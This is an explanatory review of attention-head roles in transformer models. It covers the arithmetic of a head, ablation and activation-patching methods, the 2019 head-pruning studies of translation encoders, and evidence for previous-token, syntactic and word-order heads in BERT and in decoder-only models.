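# Interpretable attention-head roles in large language models, with the evidence on retrieval and entity-tracking heads

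## What is an attention head, and how is its role tested?

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the neural-network design behind most large language models. At each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, a head selects tokens to read from and copies information from them to the current position. A transformer has many heads, from a few dozen in the encoder of an early translation model to more than sixteen thousand in the largest Llama 3 model of 2024.

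Some heads behave so regularly that researchers give them a role, a short description of what the head does, such as "attends to the previous word", that predicts its behaviour on new inputs. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found that in small translation models a few heads contributed most to the output, and that a person could name what many of those heads did. Whether this holds in large language models matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's answers from its internal computations. If heads have stable roles, people can check a large model one head at a time, but if they don't, the head may be the wrong unit to study.

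### One head, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, and the basic arithmetic of a head has changed little since. To illustrate it, I will use a small invented model that should continue "Mia has hurt" with "herself" and "Leo has hurt" with "himself". The model makes this prediction at the last token, "hurt", but the verb contains no information about the subject. One head, which I will call the "gender head", has to move that information there from the name.

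The model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, at every position, which starts as a code for the token there. Each layer contains a set of heads followed by an MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. The heads and the MLP both add their results to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each entry in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability for that entry.

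A head begins by multiplying the residual stream $x$ at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

Loosely, the query at position $i$ encodes what sort of token to read from, the key at position $j$ encodes what sort of token sits there, and the value is what the head will carry away from it. The dot product of query and key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

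$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from. Finally the head averages the values with these weights, multiplies by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream:

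$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Suppose the gender head's query at "hurt" is (2, 1, 0, 0). Keys have four entries, so the divisor is 2. Values have two entries. The first is +1 for a feminine name and −1 for a masculine one, and the second is 1 for any person's name.

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | (3, 0, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (1, 1) |
| has | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (0, 0) |
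| hurt | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (0, 0) |

The weighted average of the values is (0.844, 0.844). Suppose the output matrix converts each unit of the gender entry into +1.5 on the logit for "herself" and −1.5 on the logit for "himself", and each unit of the person entry into +2 on both. The head then raises "herself" by 2.95 and "himself" by 0.42, a gap of about 2.5 in favour of "herself". With "Leo" in place of "Mia" and the same keys, the gap is 2.5 in favour of "himself". If the rest of the model favours "himself" by 0.5 whatever the name, the full logit difference ("herself" minus "himself") is 2.0 for Mia and −3.0 for Leo. These calculations omit the normalisation steps of real transformers.

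Each head adds its own term to the residual stream, so an experimenter can remove or replace one term and leave the others in place. Vaswani and colleagues instead stack the results of all heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same computation. Heads in one layer therefore run independently of each other, although heads in later layers read the output of earlier ones.

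### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head's four matrices work in pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ enter only through the attention score, which before scaling is $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$. This pair is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ enter only through the product $W_O W_V$, which maps the residual stream at the source token to an addition at the destination. This pair is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it has attended. To justify treating the two circuits separately, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once to record its attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In their simplified models, which have no MLPs, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so the OV circuits can be studied on their own.

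An attention pattern shows which tokens a head reads from, but not how the head changes the output. For example, the invented model could have a "number head" with the same queries and keys as the gender head, so that it also puts 0.844 of its attention on "Mia". If its value matrix picked up whether the subject is singular, its output could raise "herself" and "himself" equally over "themselves". The two heads would look identical on a plot of attention weights, but the number head would not affect the choice between "herself" and "himself". A third head could match the gender head except for a minus sign in $W_O$, which would make it push towards "himself" whenever the subject is Mia.

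*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 heads, completes unfinished sentences. One begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the answer is "Mary". Three "Name Mover" heads attend to the names and copy them. When Wang and colleagues passed names through these heads' OV circuits alone, the name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two "Negative Name Mover" heads also attend to names but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the logits of the names they attend to.

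The size of an attention weight doesn't determine how much a head matters. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example in which the answer to a question is "Yuki" and the passage mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head puts 30% of its attention on that mention and adds almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while another puts 8% there and adds 1.3.

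### Translation encoders and decoder-only models

The original transformer has an encoder, which reads the whole source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation one token at a time. In the encoder, every token can attend to every other, so in the example the position of "Mia" could read from "hurt". Most large language models are decoder-only models, which drop the encoder and let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. They set the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so those tokens get zero weight. A head that attends to the next word is therefore possible in an encoder but not in a decoder-only model.

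Training also differs. Vaswani and colleagues trained on pairs of sentences, about 4.5 million for English to German, and the encoder's heads affected the translation only through the decoder. A decoder-only model learns to predict the next token at every position, so researchers can often read a late head's contribution directly from the logits, as with "herself" above.

The standard 2017 encoder has 48 heads, in 6 layers of 8, and the encoder that Voita and colleagues examined also has 48. A person can look through that many attention patterns in an afternoon. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 1,024 heads, in 32 layers of 32, for the smallest model it describes and 16,128, in 126 layers of 128, for the largest. To study 16,128 heads, researchers must first choose an automatic score, and that choice partly determines which heads they find.

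Most large language models now use grouped-query attention (*HydraHead*, 2026). This design, from *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023), divides the query heads into groups that each share one set of keys and one set of values. The largest Llama 3 model has 128 query heads and 8 such sets, so the 16 heads in each group have the same $W_K$ and $W_V$ and differ only in their query and output matrices.

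### From attention patterns to ablation

The easiest evidence to gather for a head's role is its attention pattern. Plotting the gender head's weights over a few hundred sentences shows that it attends from verbs to names. Such a plot is a good way to form a hypothesis about where the head reads, but it can't show what the head writes or whether anything later in the model uses that output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the 2019 work that made researchers wary of relying on attention patterns alone. Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights that gave the same predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly attended tokens often had little effect.

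An attention pattern can be measured by how often it matches a label. For example, a parser marks the subject of each sentence, and the experimenter counts how often the head's largest weight falls on it. The gender head would score perfectly on "Mia has hurt", but so would a head that always attends two tokens back. Longer sentences such as "Mia, who has two brothers, hurt" distinguish the two. Voita and colleagues controlled for position by comparing each head with a baseline that always chooses the most common relative position for the grammatical relation being tested. In one English–Russian model, the best head at linking verbs to their direct objects scored 78% against a baseline of 41%, which is hard to explain by position. The best head at linking nouns to their adjectives scored 74% against 72%, which is very weak evidence that it tracks the relation. Even a score well above the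 baseline shows only where the head attends.

To test whether the model depends on a head, researchers ablate it, which means disabling the head and measuring how the model's output changes. The simplest version, zero ablation, sets the head's output to zero. In the example, the logit difference for Mia falls from 2.0 to −0.5 and the model answers "himself". The head was necessary for "herself", at least with the rest of the model as it stood. But zero ablation also removes the boost of about 1.7 that the gender head gave both pronouns for any person's name, and without it the model might prefer "the" to either of them. Mean ablation instead replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. If half of these are about Mia and half about Leo, the gender entry averages to zero and the person entry is unchanged, so mean ablation removes only the gender information.

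Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation over zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, later components may rely on the average activation as a constant, and zero ablation gave them noisy results. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over their original sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice.

Removing any fifty heads might damage a model, so researchers compare ablating selected heads with ablating the same number of random ones. Gema and colleagues ablated 50 selected heads in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on a test of finding information in long texts. The score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.401 to 0.000, while with random heads it stayed between 0.358 and 0.402. Their method might pick heads that raise the answer's logit, in which case removing them would lower the score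 by construction. As a stricter control, they ablated other heads that raised the logit just as much, but from irrelevant parts of the text, and the score stayed near its starting point. ("Mean ablation" can refer to several procedures; theirs averages the head's query, not its output.) An ablation that does no harm is harder to interpret than one that does, because other heads sometimes compensate for the missing one.

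### Activation patching and path patching

Ablation shows that a head matters but not which information it carries. Activation patching narrows this down by replacing a head's output with its output on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a procedure with two prompts and three runs. The first run, on "Leo has hurt", saves the gender head's output. The second, on "Mia has hurt", provides a comparison. The third repeats "Mia has hurt" with the saved output in place of the head's own. The logit difference goes from 2.0 to −3.0, and the model predicts "himself" even though the prompt names Mia. Since the prompts differ only in the name, the effect must come from information that differs between Mia and Leo. This pair cannot reveal a component that detects a reflexive verb, because both prompts contain one.

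Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the patch changes what it tests. Copying from the wrong-answer prompt into the right-answer prompt ("noising") tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Copying the other way ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can disagree. If the model had two gender heads in parallel, either of which was enough to produce "herself", noising one would change nothing because the other would still supply Mia's gender, but denoising either one in "Leo has hurt" would restore "herself". The reverse could happen if a later MLP made "herself" more likely only when its input carried both a feminine subject and a reflexive verb, and the contrasting prompt was "Leo has met". Noising the gender head would then break the answer, but denoising it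 alone would restore nothing because the verb information would still come from "met". Denoising the MLP's output would restore the answer, because that output already reflects the computation of the earlier components. A component can therefore be sufficient in a denoising experiment and still depend on earlier components to produce the behaviour.

The result also depends on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the correct and wrong answers' logits, since heads add to logits directly. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference also improves when a patch only lowers the wrong answer's logit, so the individual logits need checking.

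Ordinary patching lets everything after the patched head recompute, which hides the route of the effect. The gender head might make "herself" more likely directly, or a later head might read the gender at "hurt" and do so. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to trace their circuit, replaces the head's output only on the route to one chosen component. They first patched the routes to the logits and found the three Name Movers, then patched the routes into those heads' queries and found four more heads, which steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. Their "direct" routes can pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads.

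There is a gap that patching one component at a time can't close. The gender head's 2.5 is its effect with everything before it in the usual state, and the number might change if an earlier head changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out what can go unnoticed. Let $a$ be the output of an earlier head and $b$ that of the gender head, each reduced to a single number, and suppose $b$ follows $a$ along a line, $b = ma + c$. Patching the earlier head moves the model along that line. Patching the gender head leaves $a$ at its usual value $a_0$. The product

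$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is zero in both cases. Two theories of the model that differ by any multiple of this product therefore fit all the single-patch data equally well, and they disagree only when both heads change together. Among cubic formulas in $a$ and $b$, which have ten coefficients, single patches leave three dimensions undetermined. With five components it is 40 out of 56.

Real models do not follow the straight line exactly, and in them Kadu and colleagues found weak evidence where the theory has none. Patching both sites at once made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible, in mean square, in 171 of 185 runs across GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They also directly tested one link in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. When they changed the earlier head, the Name Mover's contribution shifted by no more than 2.62% of its usual size in half of the runs.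 That is reassuring for this link, but they call the result exploratory, and their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

### Testing a circuit alone

Once researchers have a set of components that seems to account for a task, they can ablate everything else and see whether the set still performs it. The set and its connections are called a circuit, and its faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that it reproduces. Faithfulness depends on the type of ablation, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which type was used. In the example, mean-ablating everything except the gender head keeps the constant lean of 0.5 towards "himself", so the logit difference stays at 2.0 and faithfulness is 100%. Zero-ablating everything else removes that lean, which raises the logit difference to 2.5 and faithfulness to 125%.

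Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads reached 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. High faithfulness shows that a circuit is enough for the task on the tested prompts, but not that it includes everything the model uses. If a model had two parallel gender heads, for example, a circuit containing only one of them could still be perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking that both lost about the same amount. The losses were similar when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found removals that left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, compared with the intact model's score of 3.56. A smaller circuit, without the negative heads and the backup heads that take over after ablation, was about as faithful as the full circuit but did worse on random removals.

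Each of these results also depends on the prompts used. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates in which only the giver's name appears twice. When they added a sentence that repeated the recipient's name, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from under 1%. The heads that normally steer attention away from the giver also began attending to the second mention of the recipient, which Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit did not cover.

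## How clean were head roles in small translation models?

Voita and colleagues trained four translation models the size of the original 2017 base Transformer, each with 48 encoder heads. Three translated from English, one each into Russian, German and French, and each was trained on 2.5 million sentence pairs from WMT, an annual translation competition. The fourth also translated English into Russian, but was trained on 6 million pairs of film and television subtitles from OpenSubtitles. WMT sentences average 24 tokens and subtitles only 8, so comparing the two Russian models gives some idea of how roles vary with the text.

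### Choosing which heads to examine

They began by ranking the heads in each layer with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the predicted word's score and works backwards, dividing it among the components that produced it. Where a neuron adds up its inputs, each input gets a share in proportion to its contribution, so an input that supplied 3 out of a total of 4 gets three quarters. A head's relevance is the sum of its neurons' shares divided by the total for its layer, so the scores rank heads within a layer but don't show how much the layer itself matters. In each layer, a few heads scored far above the others.

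A simpler measure, a head's "confidence", mostly agreed with this relevance ranking. Confidence is the head's largest attention weight, averaged over tokens. Voita and colleagues then examined the attention patterns of high-ranking heads, found three that recurred, and wrote a criterion for each. This procedure could easily miss a role that only low-ranking heads had.

### Positional, syntactic and rare-word heads

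A head is positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice that position was the previous or next token. The largest weight averaged more than 0.8 for every positional head in every language pair, so these heads come close to copying from a neighbouring token.

A head is syntactic if it tracks a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than the positional baseline described earlier. Voita and colleagues scored the two directions of each relation separately, since a head might attend from verbs to their objects or the reverse. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best head in each English–Russian model, followed by that of the baseline.

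| Relation | Attends from → to | WMT | OpenSubtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | verb → subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| | subject → verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
| Direct object | verb → object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| | object → verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Adjective | noun → adjective | 74 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| | adjective → noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Adverb | verb → adverb | 48 / 46 | 38 / 33 |
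| | adverb → verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

The evidence for object heads is strong on both kinds of text. Subject heads are much better on subtitles. On WMT, the best one picked out a verb's subject only 45% of the time. Voita and colleagues suggest that the two datasets differ because 91% of WMT subjects are in the third person, compared with 47% in the subtitles, so choosing a verb form in the subtitles depends more on finding the subject. They did not test this. Of the adjective heads, only the WMT one that attends from adjectives to nouns meets the criterion. No adverb head gains 10 percentage points over its baseline, though three of the four gain 10% in relative terms.

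In the third role, one head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence. All four models had such a head, and it was by far the most relevant head in its layer. It was the one clear exception to the link between relevance and confidence, because its largest weight was usually low. In subtitle sentences whose rarest token was outside the 500 most common, the head's largest weight fell on that token 66% of the time and on one of the two rarest 83% of the time. On WMT, it fell on one of the two rarest in more than 50% of such sentences. Voita and colleagues report no baseline for this role, but a random choice in a sentence of average length would hit one of the two rarest tokens about 25% of the time on subtitles and 8% on WMT. The head therefore does favor rare tokens, although 66% is well short of the 90% they required of positional heads.

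All three criteria describe only a head's QK circuit.

### Learning which heads to remove

To find out whether the remaining heads mattered, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$, a single number that is the same for every sentence. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. They wanted training to close as many gates as possible without harming the translations, which suggests penalizing the number of non-zero gates, called the $L_0$ norm. Unlike a penalty on the size of the gates, this does not shrink the ones that stay open. But gradient descent can't use it, because each gate's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 when the gate leaves zero and is flat everywhere else.

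The way round this comes from Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, who made the gates random and trained the probability that each one is open. Their "Hard Concrete" distribution has one learned number per gate, $\log \alpha$, and three fixed settings, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\zeta$. To sample a gate, the program draws a number $u$ evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

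$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right)$$

which also lies between 0 and 1. It then stretches this to a slightly wider range, $\bar{s} = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma$, and clips anything below 0 to exactly 0 and anything above 1 to exactly 1.

Take $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$, the values that Louizos and colleagues use to illustrate the distribution, and a gate with $\log\alpha = 0$. A draw of $u = 0.2$ gives $s = 0.059$, which stretches to −0.029 and clips to 0, so the head is off for that batch. A draw of 0.6 gives a gate of 0.73, and a draw of 0.9 gives a gate of 1. Over many draws, the chance that the gate is not zero is

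$$P(g \neq 0) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

or 0.77 in this case. It falls to 0.14 at $\log\alpha = -3$ and rises to 0.99 at $\log\alpha = 3$. This probability changes smoothly with $\log\alpha$, so it can replace the count in the penalty. The full training objective is the usual translation loss plus $\lambda$ times the sum of these probabilities over all heads.

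Each open gate therefore adds about $\lambda$ to the training objective, and a head stays only if closing its gate would raise the translation loss by more than that, given the other heads still open. If two heads supply the same information, training can close one of them with little increase in translation loss. The number of heads left shows how many are enough for the task, which may be far fewer than the full model uses.

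Voita and colleagues added the gates to fully trained models and continued training, using a larger $\lambda$ when they wanted to keep fewer heads. Almost every gate ended up nearly always open or nearly always closed, so they could fix the gates at 1 or 0 and run the model as an ordinary transformer.

### What remained after pruning

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. For scale, the original transformer scored almost 1 BLEU higher with eight heads per layer than with one. After pruning, the English–Russian WMT model kept 10 of its 48 encoder heads and lost 0.15 BLEU. The subtitles model lost 0.25 BLEU and kept only 4 heads, so at least two of its six encoder layers had no attention.

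Voita and colleagues froze the decoder's weights during this pruning so that functions could not move there from the encoder. The encoder's weights kept training, so a surviving head could acquire a new function. In the subtitles model, all the roles were still present with 17 encoder heads left. With fewer heads, functions began to "drift", and some positional heads also started to track syntactic relations. Voita and colleagues conclude that specialised heads are the last to be pruned. But they labelled the heads afresh in each pruned model, so the result is better evidence that the functions persist than that particular heads keep them.

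They also put gates on all 144 heads in the model, including the decoder's self-attention heads, which read earlier words of the translation, and its cross-attention heads, which read the encoder's output. The last column below gives the score of a model trained from random weights with the same layout of heads.

| Data | Encoder heads | Decoder self-attention | Cross-attention | BLEU after pruning | BLEU from scratch |
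|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 48 | 48 | 48 | 29.6 (unpruned) | |
| | 14 | 31 | 30 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| | 5 | 9 | 12 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| OpenSubtitles | 48 | 48 | 48 | 32.4 (unpruned) | |
| | 13 | 17 | 31 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| | 6 | 9 | 13 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

Pruning removed encoder heads first. Cross-attention heads were the hardest to remove, as one would expect, since they are the decoder's only access to the source sentence. On WMT, decoder self-attention heads were almost as important. The self-attention heads that survived were mostly in the lower decoder layers and the cross-attention heads mostly in the upper ones, which suggests that the lower layers model the target language and the upper layers bring in the source. Voita and colleagues did not assign roles to individual decoder heads, which is unfortunate because decoder self-attention is the part of these models that most resembles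 a large language model.

The models trained from scratch did worse than the pruned ones, so extra heads seem to help during training even if the finished model doesn't need them. In *Losing Heads in the Lottery*, Behnke and Heafield similarly found that they could remove up to three quarters of a translation model's heads early in training, but that removing them before training lowered quality.

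### Removing heads without retraining

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed heads in a trained model without changing anything else. Their English–French model was larger, with 16 heads per layer and 96 in the encoder. When they removed encoder heads one at a time, BLEU changed by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of the 96, and it rose for 4 of those. The largest drop was 0.53, from a baseline of 36.05. This doesn't show that the other 88 heads do nothing, since some may duplicate each other, like the parallel gender heads in the earlier example.

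As a harder test, Michel and colleagues removed many heads together. They ranked all the heads in the model by how sensitive the loss was to a small change in each head's output, then removed the lowest-ranked heads first, 10% at a time. They could remove about 20% before the translations got noticeably worse, and after that quality fell sharply. The limit was about 40% in BERT, a 2018 encoder-only language model that they tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another. When they reduced one layer at a time, most layers still worked with only one head, but keeping only the best head in the last cross-attention layer lowered BLEU by more than 13 points.

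The large gap between removing 20% of heads and removing 38 of 48 arises partly because only the 20% includes cross-attention heads. *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2021) helps explain the rest by comparing methods on one German–English model with 72 heads. With 24 heads left, the sensitivity ranking gave a BLEU score of about 0. A learned ranking that also left the model's weights unchanged scored above 20, so the sensitivity ranking was a poor one. Methods that trained the weights and the gates together, including the one from Voita and colleagues, did better still at almost every number of heads. Retraining therefore accounts for a good part of the 2019 result. Li and colleagues also found $\lambda$ hard to tune. In one case, raising it from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the surviving heads from 30 to 11.

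### How much a small BLEU loss proves

Two studies from 2020 suggest that when a model loses only 0.15 BLEU after heads are removed, the removed heads may still have been useful and the remaining ones may not have been necessary.

Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained models in which seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer had fixed patterns such as "previous token" or "next token". German-to-English BLEU fell from 30.99 to 30.61, which was not a significant change. With all eight heads fixed, it was 30.56. Attention in that fully fixed encoder depends only on position, so it can't contain a syntactic head or a rare-word head. In the version with one learned head per layer, disabling the previous-token pattern lowered BLEU by about 3, while disabling the learned heads lowered it by less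 than 1. But when the decoder had one layer instead of the usual six, disabling the learned heads lowered BLEU by between 2 and 4, so the deeper decoder was probably compensating for them.

*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) replaced learned self-attention patterns with fixed ones in both the encoder and the decoder. The English–Romanian model scored 32.9 BLEU, against 33.0 with learned attention. A model with no self-attention scored 27.0. More specific tests showed losses that barely affected BLEU. For example, the fixed-attention model was worse at subject–verb agreement in English–German translation, and the gap grew with the distance between subject and verb.

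All these models trained without the missing heads from the start, so they could develop other ways to perform the same functions. Their results show that a translation model can reach a normal BLEU score without syntactic heads, but the models that Voita and colleagues studied may still have relied on theirs.

### Four claims in one

Many people took from this work the idea that heads specialise cleanly. That idea combines four separate claims: few heads matter, those heads have functions a person can name, each function holds across inputs, and the other heads can be removed. The 2019 experiments tested some of these claims much more thoroughly than others.

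Both 2019 papers tested whether only a few heads matter. Only a few do if a head matters when removing it alone changes the score. This is much less clear if heads can also matter as a group, because Michel and colleagues could not remove even half of their translation model's heads without serious damage.

Voita and colleagues tested whether the important heads have identifiable functions, but they tested only encoder heads and looked only at where those heads attend. The evidence is strong for the positional heads. For the syntactic heads, it is good for objects, mixed for subjects and weak for most other relations.

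The claim that each function holds across inputs was tested least. The accuracy figures are averages over one collection of text, and Voita and colleagues trained a separate model for subtitles instead of running one model on both kinds of text. Michel and colleagues ran the same models on a second, quite different dataset, but they did not check whether each head kept its function. They measured the effect of removing each head, and the effects on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5, which suggests that a head's importance carries over to some extent.

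Judged by BLEU, the rest of the encoder heads can be removed if the encoder is retrained, but far fewer can be removed without retraining. Decoder-only models seem to have fewer heads to spare. Sia, Mueller and Duh (*Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, 2024) trained the same kind of gates on a translation task in two models of about 3 billion parameters, and the gates switched off only about 10% of the heads. However, that share depends on the penalty for keeping gates open, and later methods such as causal head gating use gates differently.

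## Which head roles reappear in large decoder-only models?

Voita and colleagues described three head roles in translation encoders, and one of them, the previous-token head, clearly reappears in decoder-only models. It is harder to tell whether syntactic heads do, because nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2019 grammar test on a large decoder-only model. Rare-word heads have no obvious counterpart. Researchers have also described several new roles, mostly in small models, and the evidence for them in larger models varies a lot.

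### Previous-token heads

A decoder-only model can't attend to the next word, so the positional role can reappear only in heads that attend backward. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, found a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small that attends mainly to the previous token. They measured how much each head's attention pattern changes from one text to another, on a scale from 0 to 1, and this head scored only 0.004. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the same head's output and also labeled it a previous-token head.

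*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites work by Ferrando and Voita, who found that previous-token heads matter across several kinds of text in Llama 2, whose smallest version has 7 billion parameters. They also found heads that join the pieces of a split word, a role Correia and colleagues first saw in translation encoders.

### Syntactic heads

In 2019 two other groups ran versions of the same grammar test on encoder-only models. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues) tested the 144 heads of BERT-base. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues) tested the larger BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which have 384 heads each. The table gives the accuracy of the best head and then of the positional baseline, both as percentages. Htut and colleagues ignored the direction of each link, so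 their columns are not strictly comparable with the first.

| Relation | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.8 / 40.0 | 86.4 / 40.5 | 69.3 / 40.5 |
| Subject | 58.5 / 45.5 | 60.7 / 40.4 | 50.2 / 40.4 |
| Adjective | 75.6 / 68.3 | 84.0 / 78.7 | 79.3 / 78.7 |
| Adverb | 48.8 / 40.2 | 62.6 / 57.6 | 58.5 / 57.6 |

As in the translation models, the evidence is strong for objects and weak for adjectives and adverbs. Neither group found a head that handles grammar in general. In BERT-base, the best single head correctly identified the word that each word depends on in 34.5% of cases, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Clark and colleagues also trained a classifier on the attention of all heads together with information about the words, and it reached 77%. Much of the grammatical information is therefore spread over many heads.

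The review *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) describes syntactic heads as "amply shown" in large language models and translation models. Four of the five studies it cites as evidence are from 2018 and 2019 and examined translation models or BERT-style encoders. Their results may not transfer to decoder-only models, if only because these can't attend to later tokens. In English the object usually follows the verb, so a head could attend from the object to the verb but not the reverse.

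In the closest early test on a decoder-only model, Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each head's attention in GPT-2 small connects grammatically related words. The best head, the previous-token head from layer 4, scored 0.42. Neighbouring tokens in their text were related 42% of the time, so position explains the whole score. The measure also pools all relations, so a head that tracked only objects could easily score low.

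Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, studied what heads write, which the 2019 tests did not measure. Suppose a text contains "the chef sliced the onion", and at some later token a head attends mostly to "sliced". Ren and colleagues measured how strongly the head's OV circuit then raises "onion", as a share of its total increases across the words so far. In InternLM2-1.8B, a model with 384 heads, the highest scores for subjects and objects were close to 0.3. When they replaced the related word with an arbitrary one, the scores stayed below 0.1. About ten heads stood out for objects, while many more contributed to subjects. These heads seem to recall a related word as a candidate for the next token, which differs from working out the structure of a sentence. The scores also don't show whether the model depends on these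 heads.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) controls better for position. It studies how the Pythia models, a family of open models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, determine the meaning of ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", for example, the modifier shows that "lamb" means meat. In the 14-million-parameter model, one head put 0.76 of its attention on such modifiers. But when Rivière and Trott reworded the phrases to follow the pattern of "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended mainly to "of", so it was mostly a previous-token head. In the 410-million-parameter model, several heads still attended to the modifier after the rewording, and some of these also attended to the clue when it was a verb or a noun elsewhere in the sentence.

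Rivière and Trott then disabled the QK circuits of the best candidates and checked how well each model's representations still matched human judgements of word meaning. The drop in this match was about 30 times smaller in the 410-million-parameter model than in the smaller one. In the larger model's best-performing layer, disabling the candidates did no more harm than disabling control heads. The larger model's heads fitted their description better, but each mattered less, perhaps because several of them do the same thing.

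### Word order and sentence structure in larger models

In models of around 8 billion parameters, the most direct evidence for a syntactic head comes from translation. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) uses a difference in word order between French, which usually puts the noun first, as in "voiture verte" (green car), and Dutch, which puts the adjective first. The researchers ran Llama 3 8B on a prompt asking for the French phrase and patched in activations from a prompt asking for "red chair" in Dutch. Patching layer 14 made "verte" the most likely next word, so the model had adopted the Dutch word order but was still describing a green car in French. Patches at later layers also changed the language, and then the content.

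They next patched the heads of that layer one at a time. In Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, another multilingual model, patching one head in particular shifted predictions towards the patched-in word order in every combination of language and content. In the smaller mGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, several heads shared the effect. To check that the heads track word order and not language, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average for a different target language. This had little effect when the two languages had the same word order, but otherwise shifted predictions towards the substituted language's order.

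These effects are small. In Llama 3 8B, even patching the whole layer raised the probability of a word that followed the new order, but kept the original language and content, by only about 0.09 on average across the language pairs tested with such phrases. The test with averages also failed in both 8B models when the original target language was German. The search for heads covered only one layer per model, so other layers may also contain word-order heads.

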